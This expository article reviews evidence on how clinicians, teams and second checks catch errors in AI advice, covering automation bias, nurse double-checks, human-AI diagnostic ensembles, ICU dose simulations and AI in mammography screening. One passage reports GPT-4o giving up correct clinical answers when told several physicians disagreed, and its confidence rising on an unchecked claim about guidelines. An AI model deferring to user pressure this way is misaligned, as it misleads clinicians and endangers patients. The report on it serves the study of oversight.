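In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Skitka compared students working with and without the aid. When the aid failed to announce six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors.

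In the crew experiment, 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. The aid failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error. Both members of a two-person crew had to monitor the system, but only the pilot could press the response buttons. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other work.

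Participants in the experiment averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and crew size had no significant effect on either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the journal article on the experiment, describes teams and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

This is far from what independent checking would produce. Participants followed about 54% of the wrong instructions, almost the same failure rate as the very experienced mammogram readers. If two crew members had each failed independently at that rate and always resolved their disagreements correctly, a crew would have followed about 29% of the wrong instructions, or 1.8 out of six. A difference that large should have been visible with 48 crews on each side, though a small benefit could have gone undetected.

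The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and the second learned that they had to. The third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder significantly reduced errors on its own. None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes some sense, because people can check an instruction the aid gives them, but they have no reason to start checking when it misses an event.

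The participants were students on a short computer task, and the co-pilots had arithmetic to do. A pharmacist has more expertise and is there specifically to check drugs. Automation bias also persisted in a parallel NASA experiment with two-person crews of real pilots, but there were no solo pilots for comparison, so we can't tell whether the second pilot helped. Still, many ward rounds are similar, with two people watching the same display while doing other work.

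### A human second opinion beside the AI's

The crew members probably influenced each other. A hospital could avoid this by asking a colleague for an opinion before the colleague sees the AI's answer, then showing both opinions to the person who decides. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested a version of this with online workers who judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

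In the first experiment, 428 participants saw either the AI's answer alone or the AI's answer with a second opinion from another worker. The workers who gave second opinions had never seen the AI's answers, so their opinions were independent. The researchers chose workers who happened to agree with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

Participants who saw a second opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. Participants also took longer to decide when the second opinion came from someone who disagreed with the AI half the time or more.

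Lu and colleagues found that a disagreement made participants less willing to follow the AI whether or not the AI was right. The formula for two checkers holds only if people can tell which side of a disagreement is correct. The second opinions also varied in quality. A worker who agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews could have been right on 11 at most, so many of those disagreements were the worker's mistakes. A colleague who is independent of the AI but often wrong will catch some errors but also introduce new ones.

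In a second experiment, 516 participants saw the same second opinions labeled as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made little difference. In two of the four groups that received second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI's answer alone.

The third experiment had 336 participants. A control group saw only the AI's answer, while the others could request a second opinion. Those who requested one followed the AI less often when it was wrong, without rejecting it more often when it was right, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising for asking a colleague only in doubtful cases. It is also the weakest of the results, because participants chose whether to ask for help. The researchers compared those who asked with similar participants who had received no second opinions, but this can't remove every difference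 between the groups.

An independent second opinion is most useful when the team has some way to find out who is right. Clinicians can look up a drug dose or examine the patient, so they should be better at settling a disagreement about a dose than online workers are at settling one about a movie review.

### Two nurses and one drug

Hospitals have long used second checks that don't involve AI. For certain high-risk drugs, many require two nurses to verify the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives it. If redundancy is as valuable as the simple calculation suggests, this should prevent many errors.

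Zhao and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Only three studies in the review were of good quality. One found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked.

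An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether this 29% reduction, which is fewer than one error per 1,000 medications, mattered clinically. If a second nurse had caught half of the errors that the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5.

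*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from two nurses to one for checking drugs such as insulin and high-dose potassium. Staff reported four errors in seven months of single-checking, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These counts are too small to show that one nurse is as safe as two.

*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit in public and private hospitals, is more favorable to double-checking. It found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the drug. But the audit covered only errors that had already happened, so it can't show how many errors the checks prevented. Wards that double-check may also differ from other wards in ways that make errors less harmful.

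*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. That is a stronger conclusion than "insufficient evidence", and the difference matters because many of the studies may not have tested a real second check. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, most comparative studies in the Koyama review did not define an independent check or investigate whether nurses had performed one.

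Zhao and colleagues report that in observational studies, nurses performed the required double-check for between about half and nearly all of doses. They skipped it when the ward was busy, when no second nurse was available or when they thought the risk was low. Even when they did the check, it was not necessarily independent. One nurse may read the dose aloud while the other nods, and both sign the record whether or not the check was independent.

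*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation on giving opioids safely, illustrates how little checking may take place in a double-check. Participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common was the dose, which 48% checked.

A hospital that wants a second check on AI-recommended doses could repeat this failure by having a pharmacist tick a box after the doctor has accepted the recommendation, then counting the ticks as proof of safety. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems that record whether a check took place have increased compliance in some studies, but staff can complete a check without doing it independently. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining what an independent check is, requiring it only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do it.

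### Physicians and models that make different mistakes

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from a study in which neither saw the other's answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practice on patient cases. Physicians on the platform had submitted 40,762 answers, mostly single diagnoses or short ranked lists. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

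A computer program then combined the answers into one list. It first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis points for its position in each source's list, with full points for first place, half for second and a third for third. It gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases, and added up the points.

Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either achieved alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Groups of several physicians and models did better still, and they outperformed groups of only physicians or only models.

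This was because physicians and models tended to miss different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, and groups of five physicians named it in 55% to 65%. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

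A version of the two-checker formula that allows for unequal miss rates converts these percentages into a correlation of roughly 0.3 for both the most and the least accurate model. Physicians and models tend to get the same cases wrong, but their errors overlap much less than they would if both reasoned the same way.

This estimate probably doesn't apply to a physician who reads the AI's answer first. The physicians in this study had no AI advice to follow, so they couldn't copy the models' mistakes out of automation bias. A program also combined the answers by a fixed rule, so no junior doctor had to persuade a senior one.

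Zöller and colleagues caution that the cases may have left out common, straightforward illnesses, as well as very rare or difficult ones. The benefit they found is therefore probably an upper limit on the benefit in practice. The models they used, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old now. A better model misses fewer diagnoses, so a physician has fewer to add. The physician might still be the only one to catch a particular mistake, though.

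In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) call it "complementarity" when a team of people and AI does better than either could alone, and they describe the evidence for it as mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with a specially designed AI system scored 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of clinicians working with it. The AI helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they improved on its performance.

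Average scores like these can't show whether a human check is worth having. A clinician who follows the AI on easy cases, rejects some of its good answers and stops one fatal mistake may score lower on average than the AI alone. To judge whether the check is worthwhile, a hospital would have to count the dangerous AI errors the clinician caught and measure the harm from the good advice the clinician rejected.

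Zöller and colleagues suggest a way to use people's independent judgment that takes less of physicians' time. A physician and a group of models would each make a diagnosis, and a second physician would join only if they disagreed or the first physician was unsure. The extra check would go to doubtful cases, but it would miss those in which the first physician and the models confidently made the same mistake.

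### Do several AIs count as several checks?

Another AI model costs much less than another physician, so a hospital may prefer to add models, and this can improve accuracy. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), an early test, found that single models included the correct diagnosis in their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, and that combining the lists of three models raised this to 75.3%. In the Zöller study, the combined list of all five models was also more likely to contain the correct diagnosis than any single model's list, but its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's.

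Models share more mistakes with each other than with physicians, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than you would expect from its accuracy alone. Zöller and colleagues found that two models were more likely to give the same first diagnosis than a model and a physician were, especially when both members of the pair were wrong.

How much a clinician should trust several AIs that agree depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three systems each choose between two options and are right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they rely on one shared judgment in half of cases, it is right only about 76% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 70% of the time, and the second and third systems add nothing. A clinician who sees only three matching recommendations cannot tell which of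 these situations applies.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how people respond to advice from panels of AIs. In their main experiment, 260 participants in Japan made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

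Three AIs led to better final answers than one on two of the three subjects. Accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, with no significant change for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any subject.

More worryingly, participants who were right at first often gave up their answer after the AIs recommended the wrong one. When two of the three AIs were wrong, these participants kept their correct answer 60% of the time for income, 75% for reoffending and 65% for dating. When all three were wrong, these figures fell to 21%, 42% and 32%.

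One dissenting AI made participants much more likely to stick with a correct answer. On two subjects, a single dissent in a panel of five also made them less likely to switch to the majority's answer. But when the panel split three to two, participants became less confident and their accuracy did not improve. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the conflicting advice confused them.

The participants were not clinicians, and the AIs were simple prediction models with explanations written by a language model. The AIs had also all learned from the same 500 examples, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to systems with more varied training. The results still suggest that a hospital should show a dissenting model's answer alongside the majority view. A doctor or pharmacist who is supposed to provide an independent check should also record their own answer before seeing the panel's.

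Adding models can help with mistakes that only one model makes, such as a wrong fact about a drug, but not with errors in the information they all receive. Three dose recommenders from three companies could read the same wrong weight from the patient's record and agree on a dangerous dose. If the experiment with unanimous panels is any guide, their agreement could also make a nurse who suspects the dose is wrong less likely to trust her judgment.

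## How closely coordinated teams question and escalate AI advice

The nurse on the hypothetical ward round has to get the junior doctor to stop typing to prevent the wrong dose. Close coordination makes this possible because everyone is at the same bed and can interrupt. Someone has to notice the error, say so and be listened to, and then the team has to change the decision or escalate it to a more senior or more specialised clinician.

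The team stops an error only if every step succeeds, so its success rate can't exceed that of the weakest step. As an invented example, if each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the team stops about 66% of errors. If junior staff keep quiet about half of the errors they notice, that falls to 36%, even though they notice as many as before. Most experiments on automation bias tested people working alone, so they measured little beyond the first step, noticing the error.

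### Where a doubt gets lost

Teams have difficulty noticing an AI's mistake when its answer is the first one they hear. People tend to judge later suggestions by their distance from the first number, an effect called anchoring, and discussion can make it worse. *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known problem in group decisions: members talk more about what everybody knows than about what only one of them knows, and each repetition makes the shared information seem more reliable. On a ward round, for example, the team may spend more time discussing the dose on the screen, which everybody knows, than how light the patient felt to the nurse who turned them.

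People who notice a problem may still not speak up. According to Bienefeld and colleagues, they may doubt their own knowledge, fear embarrassment, want to avoid conflict or looking like a poor team player, or remember times when speaking up went badly. Differences in rank make all of these worse, as they can when two nurses double-check a drug. Being recorded may also discourage people from raising concerns. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, an interview study of software that listens to conversations and drafts notes, one trainee said that being watched "changes your behavior".

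When a nurse questions a dose the AI recommends, somebody has to listen. On a busy round, a colleague can easily answer "that looks high" with "that's what the system gives". A specific objection, such as that the weight in the record is wrong, is harder to dismiss, but the nurse needs time to work out why the dose looks high.

In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert paediatric diabetologists led teams through a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each team could use a GPT-4 chatbot equipped with the treatment guidelines. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts rated the chatbot −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability, but +1.4 for novelty. They had to filter its long recommendations and verify its output when they had the least time and attention to spare.

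The researchers planted no errors and had no comparison group without the chatbot, so the simulation can't show whether the extra work made teams miss anything. It does show that checking the AI adds work for the people treating the patient, which is easy to forget when a hospital tells staff to do it.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *PLOS Digital Health*) reports the decisions of all 38 intensive care physicians who took part in a simulation at Imperial College London, including the 19 in the eye-tracking study of AI explanations. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves and made 76 of them unsafe by proposing far too much or far too little fluid, vasopressor or both. One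 unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

After the physicians had seen the AI's advice and chosen a final dose, the researchers asked whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the AI's dose. The physicians' answers separate the doses they considered harmful from those they only disagreed with.

| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
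|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the AI's dose | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted senior help or a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average shift in the physician's vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average shift in the physician's fluid dose (millilitres per hour) | 80 | 40 |

The physicians clearly distinguished safe recommendations from dangerous ones. Still, they would have stopped only 63 of the 76 dangerous recommendations (83%) and let 13 through. They would also have stopped about 44 safe ones. Some of those stops may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a particular patient with sepsis, and the physicians prescribed very different amounts for the same patient before they saw any advice.

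A physician could reject the AI's dose and still move toward it. The researchers calculated how much of the distance each physician covered between the first dose and the recommended one:

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A result of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that the physician adopted it. The researchers found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice on this measure. But moving the same fraction of the way toward a more distant recommendation changes the dose more. In a hypothetical case, a physician starts at 0.10, the AI recommends 0.50, and the physician moves a fifth of the way, to 0.18. A count of rejected recommendations can miss some of this influence, because the physician rejected the AI's dose but still nearly doubled their own.

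The eye-tracking data showed that physicians paid more attention to the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but not to the chart, the monitor or the patient, so they apparently didn't go back to find out why the number was wrong. Recognizing that the advice is wrong may be enough for a doctor who has the authority to refuse it, but a nurse or pharmacist who has to convince the doctor usually needs to explain why.

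These stopping rates are probably higher than a hospital would see. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made bad advice easier to stop. Nagendran and colleagues report 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when they piloted the cases on other intensive care doctors. That is good evidence that the labels were sensible, but it also suggests that most specialists could see the danger. The physicians were also under no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient and nobody else to look after. They knew, too, that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively, on new patients. Staff may lose that reason for suspicion once a hospital has bought the software.

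### Calling a senior colleague

The physicians could also escalate by asking for senior help, or for a second opinion if they were senior themselves. They wanted to do so in 40% of trials before seeing any advice and in 57% after unsafe advice. The fall to 36% after safe advice was not statistically significant. Physicians whose doses moved most toward the unsafe recommendation also tended to ask for help, so the requests came roughly where they were needed.

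Junior physicians, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. On their own, juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. If requests for help also count as catches, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The study included 17 juniors and 21 seniors, and juniors neither stopped nor escalated two unsafe recommendations, compared with four for seniors. These numbers are too small to rank the groups, but they fit the idea that a willingness to ask for help can make up for some lack of experience. They are also a reason to make second opinions available to senior physicians.

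According to the paper's abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. These figures aren't directly comparable because only the 92% includes escalations (requests for help). Including them for safe recommendations would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often clinicians both rejected the advice and asked for help.

Counting escalation as a catch also assumes that the senior would have refused the dose. The study didn't test this, because physicians only said whether they wanted a senior, and none was consulted. If seniors had refused the escalated doses at the 83% rate of the seniors in the study, the total would be about 91% instead of 92%, so the assumption seems to make little difference to the total. It matters more on a ward, where the junior has to find the senior, perhaps wake them, and describe the case. If the description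 starts with the AI's number, the senior gets the same anchor that the junior had.

A 2023 preprint of the paper reported the same stopping rates but different rates of asking for help (65% for juniors and 25% for seniors). The rise from 83% to 92% was statistically significant in the preprint (p = 0.027) but not in the published version (p = 0.08). Several other p-values also roughly tripled, as they would after a standard correction for three comparisons. The test means little either way, because counting requests for help as catches can only raise the total.

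### A colleague who argues for the wrong dose

Each physician had two unsafe cases. In one of them, a member of the research team playing the bedside nurse argued with the physician's decision. The nurse followed a script and had up to three attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI's dose.

Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept their original decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the dangerous dose but then agreed to let it continue.

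Two reversals among 38 people is a rate of 5%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The actor was also a stranger who could give only standard answers. A junior doctor may give more weight to the views of an experienced nurse who has helped them through months of night shifts, and more still to those of a consultant. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the tool's limits and the legal position could have prevented the two reversals, but they did not test one.

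The firmness behind the 95% protects a doctor from a colleague's bad argument, but it could also make the doctor ignore a good one. In the invented round, the nurse is right and the order is wrong, and the simulation gives little idea of how often such a nurse would succeed. In a better test, the physician would accept the dose and the nurse would have information proving it dangerous.

### Shared knowledge of who knows what

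On the invented round, the team can catch the wrong weight by talking, which they couldn't do by checking separately. The nurse knows that the patient weighs nowhere near 150 kilograms, and the pharmacist knows that the recommender scales the dose by weight, but neither fact alone reveals the error. If the pharmacist asks, "Does 150 sound right to you?", the nurse can say no, and the team can correct both the dose and the record.

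The pharmacist asks the nurse because the pharmacist knows what nurses know. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system, in which each member holds different knowledge and the team shares an understanding of who knows what and how to get that knowledge. A doctor who is new to the ward may know plenty of medicine but not know that the night nurse weighed the patient.

An AI tool fits awkwardly into this system. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that many models are black boxes, so staff have trouble knowing what information the tool has. The tools they had in mind also could not alert staff to a concern unprompted, so the team got the information only if a person looked for it and spoke up.

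Staff who use a dose recommender need to know only a few things about it: which data it used, how old those data are, which patients it handles badly and what information it never receives. For example, Monzani and colleagues' chatbot could not determine whether a surprising potassium result was real or came from a damaged blood sample, and it had no access to a parent's knowledge of how the child normally behaved. A team that knows about such gaps also knows whom to ask when one of them matters.

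Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, recommend that training simulations begin with a briefing on the AI's role, scope and known limitations. A similar briefing could work for every new doctor on a ward. It could be as short as "The AI takes the weight from the admission form", which would have been more useful on this round than a lecture on machine learning.

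### Forty-five teams and a ventilator

Bienefeld and colleagues studied how real clinical teams draw on an AI and on each other. At a large Swiss teaching hospital, 180 intensive care doctors and nurses formed 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a heart attack, septic shock or a collapsed lung after an accident. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adapts its settings to the patient's breathing, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months.

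A trained observer coded 9,850 events in the videos into five kinds: asking a colleague for information, looking for information on the ventilator, using other equipment, proposing a new idea about the diagnosis, and speaking up, which meant voicing a doubt or contradicting what someone else said or did. Two doctors separately scored each team's diagnosis and treatment. The researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

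The two groups did each of these things about equally often. For instance, the better teams spoke up about six times per 20 minutes and the others about five times, which was not a significant difference. The order of events did differ. The researchers calculated whether one event directly followed another more or less often than chance would predict. In the table, values above 1.96 mean significantly more often, and values below −1.96 mean significantly less often.

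| First event | Next event | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI | New idea about the diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New idea about the diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, a new idea or an objection often followed a look at the ventilator. In good and bad teams alike, both were less common than expected after a question to a colleague. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to object when they can point to a machine, because they risk less embarrassment. They also worry that staff could "hide behind the technology" and stop voicing their own doubts.

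The second half of the table may reflect the usual order of conversation rather than anything that stops people from thinking or objecting. A question to a colleague normally leads to an answer, and perhaps another question, before anyone draws a conclusion, and the analysis looked only at the next event. The study was also observational, so the better teams may have used the ventilator more thoughtfully because they were already better, rather than the reverse. The team members had not worked together before, so they had little time to learn who knew what.

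The study can't show whether teams catch AI errors. The researchers introduced no wrong output, and the ventilator offered no diagnosis or drug dose for anyone to reject. It ventilated the patient and displayed data about the patient's lungs. When people spoke up after consulting it, they were contradicting a colleague. In one example, a team member rejected a diagnosis because the breathing pattern on the ventilator didn't fit and one lung was hard to hear.

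That is still useful because it shows team members using a machine's information in an argument. But if pointing to a screen makes it easier to contradict a colleague, it could also help someone overrule a colleague who is right when the information on the screen is wrong.

### When the screen replaces the conversation

A small trial in Finland gives some idea of what happens when team members can ask a chatbot instead of each other. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, randomly assigned eight teams of final-year students to work through 18 trauma scenarios with or without ChatGPT-4o mini. Students with access could use it as they liked, and all of them wrote to it in Finnish.

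Instructors rated teamwork from 1 to 5. All four teams without the chatbot received a 5, while the teams with it received 3, 3, 4 and 5. The instructors noted that students with the chatbot talked less, turned to the laptop or read silently, and often let the chatbot decide without enough discussion. These teams weren't slower overall, probably because they consulted the chatbot instead of talking.

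On 14 of the 18 scenarios, every team in both groups was correct. The teams with the chatbot did better on one of the others, naming the structures in each compartment of the lower leg, where all four were right and only two of the four teams without it were. On the remaining three, every team with the chatbot was wrong:

| Task | Teams correct without the chatbot | Teams correct with it |
|---|---|---|
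| Describe how to fix a broken shin bone with a nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Identify and rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs the chest opened | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Four separate teams failed on the same three questions, which looks like a common-cause failure due to the chatbot. But the researchers didn't keep the chatbot's answers, so nobody can check whether it was wrong or the students misread it. The study had only eight teams, and neither the difference in teamwork scores (p = 0.08) nor the difference in overall accuracy (p = 0.06) was statistically significant. The instructors also knew which teams had the chatbot, and the rating scale was informal. A stronger model, or one used in English, might have answered better. Even then, the students wouldn't necessarily talk more, since they have less reason to argue with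 a tool that is usually right.

Shaikh and Eppich describe a similar pattern outside medicine, in which people working in teams with an AI fall back on brief, task-focused exchanges and stop elaborating on what they know. The study behind this claim used creative tasks under time pressure, so it is weak evidence about ward rounds. Together with the Finnish trial, though, it suggests hospitals shouldn't assume their teams will keep talking as they did before they had an AI.

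### Talk that corrects an error and talk that spreads it

Talking helps a team share information, but it can also make its members' judgments less independent. A conversation in which the nurse tells the doctor the patient's weight can also spread the AI's wrong dose to everyone who hears it. If four people talk from the start, they can pool what they know, but they may end up sharing one judgment, and then their checks fail together. If they never speak, they may keep four separate judgments, but a fact that only one of them knows can't help the others.

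The AI can lose its independence in the same way if it takes part in the conversation. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o that clinicians disagreed with its answers to 216 cases it had answered correctly. The model gave up its correct answer in only 1.4% of cases when a single physician proposed a specific wrong one, but in 22.0% when three physicians did and 24.1% when a review committee did.

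Newer models may be more or less easily swayed by a user's stated opinion, but the practical problem doesn't depend on exactly how often this happens. Suppose a team has settled on the wrong diagnosis and the junior doctor types, "We all think this is pneumonia. Do you agree?" If the model's answer is yes, the team may count it as another opinion in favor, even though the team's own view partly shaped it.

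The model was just as firm when it had a poor reason. When the prompt claimed that current guidelines supported its original answer, it switched answers in at most 1.3% of cases and its stated confidence rose, although it never looked up the guidelines. So an AI that keeps its answer when the whole team disagrees hasn't necessarily found better evidence.

A team can keep some of the benefits of both independence and coordination by having members form their own views before discussing them. Independence matters most at the first stage because it determines whether anyone will disagree, and coordination matters afterwards, when the person who disagrees has to be heard. On the invented round, the senior doctor could ask what dose people expect before the junior doctor reads out the AI's number. If the pharmacist suggests half the dose on the screen, the disagreement is public before anyone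 has to contradict the AI or the doctor, which removes some of the social risk of speaking up.

None of these team studies compared that order with the usual one. All the physicians in the Imperial College simulation chose a dose before seeing the advice, so their results don't measure how much choosing first helped. Choosing first also takes time, which a patient with collapsing blood pressure may not have, and separate estimates can still rely on the same wrong weight. The nurse may have no dose in mind, but the team could ask her about something she does know, such as whether the recorded weight looks right.

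Hospitals would also need to measure how well teams question AI advice. Shaikh and Eppich note that the standard rating scales for clinical teamwork were designed for all-human teams and don't capture the quality of a decision to override an AI. A team could score well on clear communication while passing on the wrong dose. Simulations with planted errors would be more informative, provided the observers record who noticed the error, who spoke up and what happened to the order, because failing to notice an error, failing to report it and failing to correct the order need different remedies.

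## Where the AI's opinion enters a diagnosis

A busy senior doctor will sometimes forget to ask team members what dose they would each choose before they hear the AI's recommendation. A hospital can instead build this sequence into its software by deciding when the AI's answer appears, who sees it and who settles a disagreement.

Breast screening is the best place to compare these choices because many programmes build in redundancy through double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus discussion, sometimes called arbitration, determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests. Researchers can also count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, to find out later what the readers missed.

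A designer has six main options:

| Placement | Who sees what, and when | What happens on disagreement | Which error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer before judging the case | The clinician decides alone | A plausible wrong answer, or a problem the AI didn't mark |
| Clinician first, then AI | The clinician commits to a judgment, then sees the AI's | The same clinician keeps or changes the judgment | A clinician's mistake that the AI had right but the clinician wouldn't give up |
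| Both independently | Neither sees the other's answer | Another person or a panel decides | A correct warning that the panel dismisses |
| AI decides how many people look | The AI scores the case and sends it to two readers, one or none | Two readers settle it as usual, but a single reader has no colleague to disagree with | A disease that the AI scores as low risk and the only reader misses |
| AI silent unless it detects a likely mistake | The clinician works alone and sees an alert only after a doubtful decision | The clinician reconsiders | A mistake that the AI shares, or an alert that the clinician wrongly rejects |
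| AI organises information | The clinician sees sorted and highlighted data, with no answer | There is no answer to disagree with | A wrong conclusion from good data, or a problem the display leaves out |

Working systems often combine two or more of these arrangements. Most of the automation bias experiments, including the one in which radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, tested the arrangement in the first row. The large screening studies tested those in the middle rows.

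### Replacing one of two radiologists

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD study, which tested independent reading at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists saw neither each other's verdict nor the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, now with the AI's score and markings in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman.

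Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found:

| Who did the first reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI did at least as well as two radiologists. The other rows show that only the AI flagged 19 of the 269 cancers, and that it missed 23 that a radiologist flagged. The second radiologist flagged eight that both the AI and the first radiologist had missed. As in the study that combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses, people and software missed different things.

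"The AI alone" is a slightly misleading label, since two radiologists still decided which of the flagged women to recall. The study counted cancers only in women whom a reader flagged and the radiologists then recalled, so it can't show how many cancers all three readers missed or how many the radiologists dismissed in discussion. The researchers had used old mammograms to set the AI's threshold in advance, at the level where one radiologist plus the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A different threshold would have given different results. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the study, although according to the paper the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

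Replacing a human reader with an AI also moves work from the first reading to the arbitration panel. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an analysis of past cases from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), calculated that using an AI as the second reader would cut first-stage human readings by 46% but raise arbitration readings by 60%. Arbitration takes longer per case, so total reading time would fall by only 32%. A human with the AI would have found more cancers overall than two human readers, but would have missed 40 that the two humans had detected, 35 of them high-risk.

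### Cancers that only the AI flags

If the AI and the radiologists read independently, the AI contributes mainly by finding cancers that the radiologists missed. A panel then reviews each of these images, in which one or two colleagues saw nothing. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD that shows what the panels did.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
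|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Of 1,000 mammograms that only one radiologist flagged, the panels recalled 142 women, and about five of them had cancer. Of 1,000 that only the AI flagged, they recalled 46, and about ten had cancer. A lone flag from the AI was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, yet the panels recalled women about a third as often.

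Dembrower's team suspects that radiologists rely less on a flag from software than on one from a colleague. That may be right, but the team also suggests that the signs in these images were harder for a person to see. If the panels recalled only the women with the clearest signs, a high cancer rate among them is weak evidence about the 954 they didn't recall. Some of those 954 may have had a cancer that the panel dismissed, and we can learn how many only from the interval cancers of the following years.

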